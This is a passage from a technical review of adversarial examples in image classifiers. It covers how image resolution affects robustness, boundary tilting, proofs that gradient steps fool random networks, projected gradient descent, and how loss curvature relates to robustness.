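| AI-generated pictures | 7.11 × 10^−5 | 3.08 × 10^−6 | 2.2 steps, falling to 0.4 |

In all three datasets, a smaller change was enough to cause a misclassification at higher resolution, even in networks with defences. A ResNet50 with no defence needed an even smaller change. On food images, 0.9 of a step was enough at the lowest resolution and 0.3 at the highest. Forcing a particular wrong label took a typical change only 1.5 to 2 times as large, averaged over the possible labels.

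The rate of the decline varies much more than its direction. Between 64 and 400 pixels a side, √d grows 6.25-fold, so the √d rule implies the typical change should shrink by the same factor. In the table it shrinks 2.4- to 4.8-fold, but the most robust type of network sometimes differs between the two resolutions. For adversarially trained ResNet50, the typical change shrinks 2.4-fold on seeds and on food, but 15-fold on the AI-generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when the classifier has to rely on weak cues, as it does when telling one image generator from another.

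The same study tested a theory that puts the cause in the geometry of the data. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a cube lies close to any region that fills half of it, an effect known as concentration of measure. Shafahi and colleagues used this to prove a result for any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube of possible images to a given class. An image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

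1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere. If a class were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1. At a distance of 1.7, fewer than one image in 50,000 would then be safe.

Real classes are much less spread out than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the images of each class and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. For seed images at 32 by 32 pixels, their average estimate implies that U is at least e^(0.8 × 3,072), which has more than 1,000 digits. The formula then gives a probability far below zero, so it provides no guarantee.

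The estimate is rough because the seed and food collections had only a few hundred original images per class, so the researchers flipped, rotated and cropped them to make at least 30,000 variants, which probably vary less than real images do. But the estimate would have to be wrong by about a thousand orders of magnitude for the guarantee to hold.

This rules out one theorem as an explanation for natural images, but the data may still contribute to the vulnerability. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of dimension comes mainly from how real data occupy a high-dimensional space or from neural network architecture.

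### When linear classifiers resist attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, challenged the linear explanation by showing that a linear classifier of high-dimensional images can have no adversarial examples. They generated images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and give the right half roughly equal weights. Following its gradient turns the right half from black through grey to white, so the label changes only when a person would also say the class has changed.

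Tanay and Griffin also objected to the arithmetic. If an image gets larger while the weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes, the attacker's effect on the output and the output on the unchanged image both grow with d, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, enlarging the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

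This seems to contradict Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that larger images were easier to attack. The results differ because of how well the weights match the image. The digit classifier's weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, a template that matches its digits over much of the picture. Enlarging the picture and template together therefore also strengthens the classifier's correct response. Random weights don't match the image, so their contributions to the output on a clean image largely cancel, while the attacker's contributions all add up.

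Trained deep networks seem to lie between the two. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap grew as √d. They suggest that networks tend to revert to the behaviour of their random initial weights away from their training examples. If so, extra dimensions help the attacker when training leaves the network sensitive to directions unrelated to the classes, and strong enough regularisation can remove that advantage.

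A third objection is that linearity alone does not predict why perturbations look different in linear and deep models. Changes that fool a linear digit classifier are plainly visible and resemble its template, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs are faint and look like noise.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the observation that real images hardly vary in some directions of the input space. A classifier can tilt its boundary along such a direction while changing its labels for only a few real images, and the tilt can bring the boundary very close to all of them.

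In one worked example, the data follow a normal distribution whose variance along one direction is a million times smaller than along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, so test accuracy would barely change. But the tilt reduces the distance from a class's centre to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16, so an attacker needs only about a sixth of the perturbation.

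In their experiments with linear support vector machines, weak regularisation let the boundary tilt to fit the training data. Very strong regularisation brought it close to the plane midway between the class averages, where adversarial examples were weakest. There is less evidence for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. This would fit Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that regularisation reduced vulnerability, but smaller gradients alone could also explain that finding.

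Boundary tilting is an alternative to the linear explanation of why adversarial examples exist, but it is consistent with the linear explanation of why they are easy to find. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is perpendicular to the decision boundary no matter how much the boundary tilts, so a single gradient step is still the shortest way across.

### Other explanations

A direct test of the linear explanation is to make a network less linear and check whether it becomes more robust. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried this by training small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and attacking them with FGSM. More weight decay clearly lowered the networks' confidence under attack, but the accuracy curves kept crossing, so they concluded only that linearity is related to high confidence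 in wrong answers.

However, weight decay is a poor way to vary linearity. Halving every weight in a ReLU network without bias terms leaves the network exactly as linear and its predicted labels unchanged. Only its confidence falls. Li and colleagues could therefore have seen much the same pattern whether or not linearity causes the errors.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, blame the sheer extent of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that it saw, say, a cat. After repeating this many times, they measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using

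(λ_1 + … + λ_d)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_d²),

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. This equals d if the images vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of a single class it was about 10. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, they argue, any image must lie close to it. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions.

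Across 18 networks of varying robustness, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions and needed larger changes to noise before they confidently classified it as "cat". Even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions. But the two measurements are linked by the way Salvatore and colleagues collected the images, which started as random noise that varies in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to get noise classified as a cat, the resulting images will still vary in nearly all of those directions. The high dimension could therefore be either a consequence or a cause of the vulnerability.

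Other researchers explain adversarial examples by what the network has learned, such as features that predict the label but mean nothing to people. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. For ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, they report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so it is still unclear whether superposition makes networks of that size vulnerable.

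## Proofs that gradient steps succeed on random networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that an untrained network has a large input gradient. A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a step along it changes the label, because the slope may flatten before the score reaches zero. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers proved a series of theorems showing that for most random networks the slope does not flatten first.

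These theorems concern networks with random weights and a single output score f(x), whose sign is the label. The probabilities are over the random draw of the weights, with the input fixed. The input usually has length √d, so that a typical coordinate has size 1, and each weight has variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to its unit.

### Shrinking layers

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is vanishingly narrow compared with the one before. Their attack follows gradient flow, the path gradient descent would trace with infinitely small steps. A path of length about √(ln d) flips the sign of the network's output with probability approaching 1 as the input dimension d grows. The input has length √d, so the relative change shrinks towards zero.

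The starting score is at most about √(ln d) in size, so the attack succeeds if the slope stays above some constant along the path. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when units switch on or off. Only about ln d of the strongly active units in any layer can switch off over such a short path, far fewer than the number of units in the layer. Because each layer has many more inputs than outputs, the units that remain active can still change the next layer in every direction, which keeps the gradient from vanishing.

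Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on networks trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. The networks had two to eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The images had length 28 as vectors, and for most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The theorem did not cover these networks because their weights were not random and their hidden layers did not shrink. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the shrinking condition is unnecessary and that a similar theorem holds for convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image.

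### One step on a two-layer network

A year later, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, replaced the continuous path with one step. Their network has k hidden units and computes

f(x) = (a_1ψ(w_1 · x) + … + a_kψ(w_k · x))/√k,

where ψ is the activation function, each w is a random weight vector of length about 1, and each a is +1 or −1 at random. The proof compares the sizes of the score, the gradient and the curvature.

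Each w · x has size about 1, so the k terms in the sum also have size about 1, and their signs are random. Their sum has size about √k, and dividing it by √k gives a score of order 1. For ReLU units, the score's standard deviation is about 0.7.

The gradient is a similar sum, but each term is a vector a·ψ′(w · x)w of length about 1. The gradient's length is therefore also of order 1, and for ReLU units it is again about 0.7.

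Curvature is harder to bound. In a fixed direction u, each unit contributes a term proportional to (w · u)², which is about 1/d. The random signs cancel most of the sum, so the second derivative in that direction is also about 1/d. But the attacker chooses her direction after seeing the weights, so the proof has to bound the curvature in every direction, which it does by checking a grid of them. The number of directions in the grid grows exponentially with d, and the largest of that many roughly normal values is about √d times the typical one. The curvature is therefore at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

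Over a distance r, the gradient changes by at most about r/√d. Since its length is about 1, it barely changes until r approaches √d, the length of the input itself. Bringing a score of about 1 to zero along a slope of about 1 takes a distance of only about 1, so the attacker never needs to reach the larger distances where the function may be very complicated. For a 224 by 224 color image, √d is 388, so the step is about a quarter of 1% of the input's length.

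A lemma turns this comparison into a proof. Write g for the gradient at x, and let η be the change in score that the attacker wants. The linear prediction is that the step ηg/‖g‖² changes the score by exactly η. The lemma bounds the error:

|f(x + ηg/‖g‖²) − (f(x) + η)| ≤ |η| · max ‖g − ∇f(x + δ)‖/‖g‖,

where the maximum is over every δ no longer than the step. To prove it, one integrates the slope along the step, since the slope at each point differs from the predicted one by no more than the relative change in the gradient.

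Bubeck and colleagues choose η with the opposite sign to f(x) and with |η| at least ten times |f(x)|, and show that the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length during the step. The new score is then within |η|/10 of f(x) + η. Since |f(x)| is also at most |η|/10, the score must change sign.

The theorem covers L2 distance and a step along the gradient itself, but the bound on the gradient's change holds for steps in every direction, so the argument extends to FGSM. The gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, so a sign step changes the score about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same L2 length. FGSM therefore needs a step about 25% longer to change the score by the same amount.

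For smooth activation functions, the theorem allows any width from a constant up to just below exponential in d. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the proof for ReLU networks instead counts the units that switch on or off. A step of length R switches a given unit with probability at most about R√(2 ln d/d), which is 1.3% for a step of length 1 on the 224 by 224 image. The gradient can still jump at distances far below 1. The proof shows that at most 4d units switch between two very close points, and it keeps the jump small by requiring many more hidden units than that, at least on the order of d(ln d)². The width must also stay below about e^(d^0.24).

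These conditions describe what happens as d grows, so they guarantee little for any particular network. With every unspecified constant set to 1, no width satisfies the exact ReLU conditions for a 224 by 224 image. But in experiments with one hidden layer, a step of at most 20 times the gradient flipped the output's sign for every sample once d and k were both above 50. That limit is generous for small inputs, allowing a step twice as long as the input at d = 50. However, the average step needed stayed roughly constant as d grew, so it shrank relative to the input. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but had to be larger before every sample flipped.

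Bubeck and colleagues also note that for ReLU networks the attacker can replace the gradient with the direction a_1w_1 + … + a_kw_k. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so a single perturbation, added or subtracted, works on most inputs.

### More layers

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that one step is enough for ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. Their condition on width is

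d_min ≥ c_1 (ln d_max)^(c_2) · ln(1/δ),

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest widths, counting the input as a layer, δ is the chance of failure, and c_1 and c_2 depend on the depth. Layers can widen or narrow along the way, provided the widest is not close to exponentially wider than the narrowest. This also covers two-layer ReLU networks with about as many hidden units as inputs, which the two earlier theorems had missed.

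The proof again shows that the gradient hardly changes near x, but a change at one layer now passes through all the others. To bound the gradient's change at every nearby point, the proof checks a grid of points, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues keep the grid small by building it at the narrowest layer so far, which they call a bottleneck. Later layers depend on the input only through the bottleneck, so its width sets the grid's dimension.

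The theorem's constants are enormous. In the proof, c_2 is 240 for each hidden layer, so a network with one hidden layer and a 224 by 224 input would need more than 10^250 units in its narrowest layer, even with the other constants set to 1. The perturbation that the theorem guarantees also grows exponentially with depth.

Some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, all of a suitable large width, has a 90% chance of giving nearly the same score to every input of a given length. No small perturbation can then change the label, because all these inputs have the same one. The reason is that each layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. If θ is the angle before a wide layer, the cosine of the angle after it is on average

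(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Two inputs at right angles are 71 degrees apart after one layer and 60 degrees after two. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, d³ is about 29 billion layers, so this is no defence for a practical network. A classifier that gives every input the same label would also be useless.

### Any width, and why existence is not enough

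Both 2021 papers left open what happens when the width is exponential in d, which raised the odd possibility that extremely wide networks might be more robust than merely wide ones. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, settled this by removing the upper limit on width, for two-layer networks and for deeper ones of fixed depth. They also allowed any continuous, non-constant activation function whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

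Earlier proofs showed that f is nearly linear in every direction around x. Montanari and Wu show this only along the gradient, the only direction the attacker needs. The gradient depends on the same random weights as f, which makes the proof harder. They therefore split the first layer's weights into a part that determines how the units respond to x and a remainder that is independent of those responses. Given the first part, the remainder is still random noise, so standard results about averages apply to it.

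In their limit for a two-layer ReLU network, a gradient step of length r flips the sign of the output with the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −r and r. This probability is 68% for a step of length 1, 95% for length 2 and 99.7% for length 3, however large the input is. The general theorem gives no rate at which real networks approach such limits, but Montanari and Wu prove an explicit bound for two-layer networks whose activation function has bounded slope.

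These proofs also separate the question of why adversarial examples are so common from the question of why FGSM finds them so easily. Isoperimetry, the geometric fact behind the concentration-of-measure theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, implies that when inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere and each label covers a fair share of it, almost every input lies near the boundary. This would explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why FGSM finds them easily, because it gives the attacker a distance and no direction. When the network is nearly linear, the gradient provides that direction.

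Montanari and Wu observe that a random network's function becomes rougher as depth increases, and they conjecture that a single gradient step would be less likely to find adversarial examples in very deep networks. Isoperimetry would still guarantee that such examples exist nearby if the network gave each label to a fair share of inputs.

The proofs for convolutional networks came in the same two stages. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for random networks of any width, but did not show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, then proved that one gradient step of constant length finds an adversarial example with probability at least 95%, if no input value exceeds 1 in size. When most input values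 are also well away from zero, the step is about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of input values. This is essentially the shortest step possible, since even a random linear function requires a change of that order.

Their theorem requires a fixed depth, a large enough image, and a number of channels (values per image position) that does not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which rules out ReLU but not its smooth variants. The proof was difficult mainly because a convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position and so contains much less randomness than a fully connected one. Daniely and Mehalel used a Fourier decomposition to split each layer into small independent blocks, then bounded how far each block can stretch its input.

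### Trained networks

A network has random weights before training, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour their proof relies on. Training does not always preserve it, because adversarial training against one-step attacks produces networks that partly resist them, though attacks with more steps still succeed. Bubeck and colleagues wrote in 2021 that explaining this theoretically remained a challenge.

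The theorems about trained networks instead rely on the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to settle on one kind of solution when many fit the data equally well. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by gradient flow with the logistic or exponential loss until they classify every training example correctly. Earlier work had shown that the weights then approach a stationary point of a margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A large margin in this sense does not guarantee that the examples are far from the decision boundary.

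At such a point, a hidden unit that raises the score has weights made up of positively labelled training examples minus negatively labelled ones, and a unit that lowers the score has the reverse. An attack can use the sum of all positive examples minus the sum of all negative ones. If the examples are nearly orthogonal, adding a little of this vector to an input excites every unit that raises the score and suppresses every unit that lowers it. Vardi and colleagues prove that a perturbation along this direction, with length on the order of √(d/m), changes the predicted label of every training example, where m is the number of training examples. If m is proportional to d, a constant length is enough, although the input has length √d.

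Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network for the same data, but gradient flow does not converge to it. Each hidden unit in this network responds to a single training example. If the examples are nearly orthogonal, fooling the network on any of them takes a perturbation at least about a quarter as long as the input.

The assumptions about the data are severe. Both labels must be reasonably common, all inputs must have length √d, and m can be at most

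(d + 1)/(3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples. With d = 3,072 and perfectly orthogonal examples, this allows 1,024 of them. If just one pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1, it allows three. An extension permits larger datasets if few examples sit exactly at the margin, and in experiments the same perturbation changed almost all labels even when m was much larger than d.

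This theorem, too, is more about whether adversarial perturbations exist than about gradient attacks. It covers only training examples. The perturbation is a fixed direction computed from the training data, which is worse for the defender in one respect, because an attacker who has the data can compute the direction without access to the network.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the result to networks that also classify new data well. It again assumes two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow with the same losses, but on data that form clusters with little correlation between them. The trained networks are not robust, even though robust networks exist.

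In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) keep the clustered data and the two-layer network but replace ReLU with a polynomial version of it. They prove that gradient flow then reaches a network that both generalises and resists small attacks. Whether training by gradient descent produces a vulnerable network therefore depends partly on the activation function.

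## Smooth loss surfaces and multi-step attacks

One gradient step is enough on most random networks, but it often fails on trained ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The network still classified 38.0% of the images correctly after FGSM, which takes a single step, but only 0.2% after an attack with 20 smaller steps. Nearly all the images still classified correctly after FGSM therefore had adversarial examples within the same budget.

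FGSM misses them because the gradient turns on the way. Close to an input x, the loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, the d by d table of second derivatives. At x + δ the gradient is about g + Hδ. If Hδ is small compared with g, the signs that FGSM took from the gradient at x stay correct for the whole step. If it is large, some derivatives change sign partway, and FGSM keeps pushing those coordinates in what is now the wrong direction.

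### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this by taking shorter steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Under an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient there and move every coordinate by a step size α in the direction of its derivative's sign.
3. Pull back any coordinate that has moved more than ε from the original image or has left the valid pixel range.
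4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection in the third step,

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))).

Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and scales the total change back to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

A curved example with two inputs shows the difference from FGSM. Let a and b be the changes to the two inputs as fractions of the budget, so both must lie between −1 and 1. The score for the correct label is

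s = 0.4 − 0.3a − 0.2b + 0.4ab,

and the network makes an error when s falls below zero. At the original input both derivatives are negative, so FGSM raises a and b to 1. The linear prediction is a score of −0.1, but the actual score is 0.3 and the label stays correct. The derivative with respect to b is −0.2 + 0.4a, which turns positive once a passes 0.5. From then on, raising b helps the defender.

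The table traces PGD with a step size of half the budget, starting from the random point (0.1, −0.2).

| Step | a | b | Score | Derivative by a | Derivative by b | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.40 | −0.38 | −0.16 | Raise both |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.23 | −0.18 | 0.04 | Raise a, lower b |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.06 | −0.38 | 0.20 | Raise a, lower b |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.04 | −0.58 | 0.20 | Raise a, lower b |

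The second step would raise a to 1.1, so the projection returns it to 1. The third step changes the label. A fourth reaches the corner (1, −1), where the score is −0.1, the lowest possible within the budget.

PGD can fail from a different starting point. From (−0.6, 0.8), it moves to the corner (−1, 1) and stays there, because both derivatives point out of the permitted square. The score at that corner is 0.1, so the label is still correct. To reduce this risk, attackers use restarts, running PGD again from other random points and keeping the best result.

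### The landscape experiments

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD stops at widely varying losses on real images, which have thousands of coordinates instead of two. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. In 20 PGD runs from random points around the same image, the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. For five images from each dataset, they then ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks, but just as concentrated.

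The runs ended at different points. The distances between these points were close to the expected distance between two random points within the budget, which is about 1.4 in L2 norm for a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues compare this to the common belief that a network's training loss has many local minima of nearly equal quality in weight space.

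Some of the successful perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. They started in a direction that lowers the loss, so a single gradient step from the image could not have found them. The correlation with the original gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew.

### A good maximum and the best one

An attacker needs only one point where the label changes, so if thousands of separate maxima all have a high enough loss, it hardly matters which one she reaches. To claim that an image is safe, a defender has to know that the loss at even the highest maximum is too low to change the label.

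The clustering does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture only that gradient-based methods will not find significantly better maxima than PGD does. Their 100,000 starts do limit how easy such a maximum could be to reach. If one start in 30,000 led to it, the chance of missing it every time would be under 4%. But in high dimensions, an important region can occupy very little volume. For example, a region that covers half the permitted range in 20 coordinates and the full range in all the others takes up about a millionth of the whole.

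Exact verification shows how much PGD can miss. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the attack as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit that a perturbation within the budget could switch on or off. A solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The table gives their results for four MNIST networks with the same small architecture, each trained against a different perturbation budget. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes images the network misclassified without any attack.

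| Budget | Error with no attack | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD was most likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget. This is compatible with the clustering, because when the highest loss within the budget is only just enough to change the label, an attack that stops at a slightly lower local maximum fails.

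These networks had only 4,804 ReLU units and were trained in an unusual way, by minimising a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss, so the shares may not apply to other models. PGD finds an adversarial example for nearly every image on an ordinarily trained network, so the uncertainty matters mainly when measuring a robust model. Restarts reduce it somewhat. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy under a 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts raised PGD's success rate on vision transformers and on CLIP models, which match images with text.

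PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to local maxima. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) found that gradient attacks overestimate robustness even on conventionally trained networks, partly because of numerical instability when gradients are close to zero. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) gives a likely example. Ten-step PGD failed to fool an ordinary ResNet50 on 0.25% of images. On those images, the absolute values of the loss derivatives summed to 0.03 on average, compared with about 3,000 on the others. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that use several different loss functions, fooled the network on every image. PGD had probably failed because the loss around those few images was too flat to guide it.

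### Measuring curvature and local linearity

Researchers have measured how sharply the loss bends in several ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the eigenvalues of H, which give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all zero, the loss is locally linear. Instead of computing the full table of second derivatives, they used the approximation

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x))/h,

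which gives the product of H with any direction z from two gradients. The distance h has to be large enough to matter to an attacker. In a ReLU network, a smaller h could miss the bending that occurs as units switch on and off.

They applied this to 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. A few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. The curvature fell sharply after they trained the networks on adversarial examples for another 10 to 20 passes through the data.

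The gradient also lined up more closely with the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, their cosine similarity rose from 0.43 to 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. This alignment makes a single attack step more effective because, when the gradient lies exactly along an eigenvector of H, moving along it changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

A second measure compares the loss directly with its linear prediction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define

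γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ| over all δ within the budget.

γ is the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within the budget. Qin and colleagues estimated it with a 50-step search, so their values could be too low. They compared networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 but different numbers of PGD steps in the training attack. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, several times the loss above which a ten-label classifier must make an error. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1. Under a strong attack, the networks with large γ had 0% accuracy and the others had about 46%. Adversarial training therefore smooths the surface only when the training attack is strong enough.

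Halving the loss everywhere halves both measures without making the surface any straighter. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) corrects for this dependence on scale with normalised curvature, the largest curvature divided by the length of the gradient. The reciprocal of normalised curvature is roughly the distance an attacker could move before the gradient might change by its own length.

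Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured all of these quantities except γ on ImageNet, using versions of a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. One was trained normally, another adversarially, and a third without adversarial examples but with a penalty on the size of its input gradient. In place of γ they measured a local linearity error, comparing the loss at a point between two random points within the budget with a straight-line interpolation of the losses at those two points.

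| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 | Length of gradient | Largest curvature | Normalised curvature | Local linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 28.7 | about 10^6 | about 10^4 | 3.6 × 10^−3 |
| Gradient penalty | 51.6% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 1.9 × 10^−5 |
| Adversarial | 56.2% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 | 8.2 × 10^−6 |

The ordinary network's averages are imprecise because the values vary enormously between images and a few extreme ones dominate. But adversarial training reduced the gradient about 90-fold and the normalised curvature more than a thousandfold, so the robust networks almost certainly have lower values of both.

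The two robust networks have almost the same curvature at the original image, although one correctly classifies 4.6 percentage points more of the images under AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the path from 1,000 clean images to their attacked versions and found that the gradient-penalty network's curvature rose steeply just after the path left the clean image, and its loss then climbed higher than the other network's. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) describes a similar pattern in networks whose inputs have artificially added dimensions. The loss can be flat at a training image and curve sharply upwards along the added dimensions. Curvature measured only at the image therefore doesn't fully show how the loss will change during an attack.

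### Why smoother networks are harder to fool

A smooth loss surface makes the attacker's optimisation easier, yet the networks with the smoothest surfaces are among the most robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed this in their CIFAR-10 results, which list accuracy after each attack.

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
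| After further training on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the second network, FGSM does almost as well as 20 steps of PGD. The researchers call such models "easier to fool", meaning that simple attacks work about as well as complex ones. But the maximum loss is lower on this network, so both attacks achieve less, even though FGSM gets close to that maximum in one step.

The definition of γ makes this precise. Under an L-infinity budget, the loss can rise by at most

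ε · (|g_1| + … + |g_d|) + γ(ε, x).

The first term is the increase in loss that FGSM's linear approximation predicts, and the second is the most that curvature can add to it. Successful adversarial training makes both terms small. FGSM then comes close to the maximum loss, but on many images that maximum is too low to change the predicted label.

Curvature can also bring adversarial examples closer. Suppose the loss must rise by c to change the label, the gradient has length G, and the largest curvature is ν. If the loss is exactly quadratic and bends upwards most sharply along the gradient, a step of length r raises it by Gr + νr²/2. Setting this equal to c gives the shortest successful perturbation,

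r = (G/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1).

With G = 1 and c = 1, the attacker needs to move a distance of 1 on a slope with no curvature, 0.73 when ν = 1, 0.36 when ν = 10 and 0.13 when ν = 100. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that this formula gives a lower limit on the distance when the gradient points in some other direction.

They present their findings as a challenge to Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed vulnerability on networks being too linear, but the two accounts are easier to reconcile than this suggests. In the linear explanation, the damage depends on how steep the loss is, whereas curvature measures how much the steepness changes. A linear network is therefore easy to fool only if its loss is steep.

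To test whether low curvature itself causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples, instead penalizing the change in the gradient over a short step. The penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. Under a gradient-free search, the wider network's accuracy was 44.5%, so the penalty had not merely hidden adversarial examples from PGD.

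This shows that smoothing the surface gives most of the benefit of adversarial training, but it doesn't isolate curvature as the cause. The gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues targets steepness, yet it lowered curvature as much as adversarial training did. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* likewise reports that a gradient penalty unexpectedly reduced normalised curvature. Smoother activation functions also don't always improve robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that robustness was highest when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell above and below that range. But its explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas an attacker changing the input faces the curvature with respect to the input.

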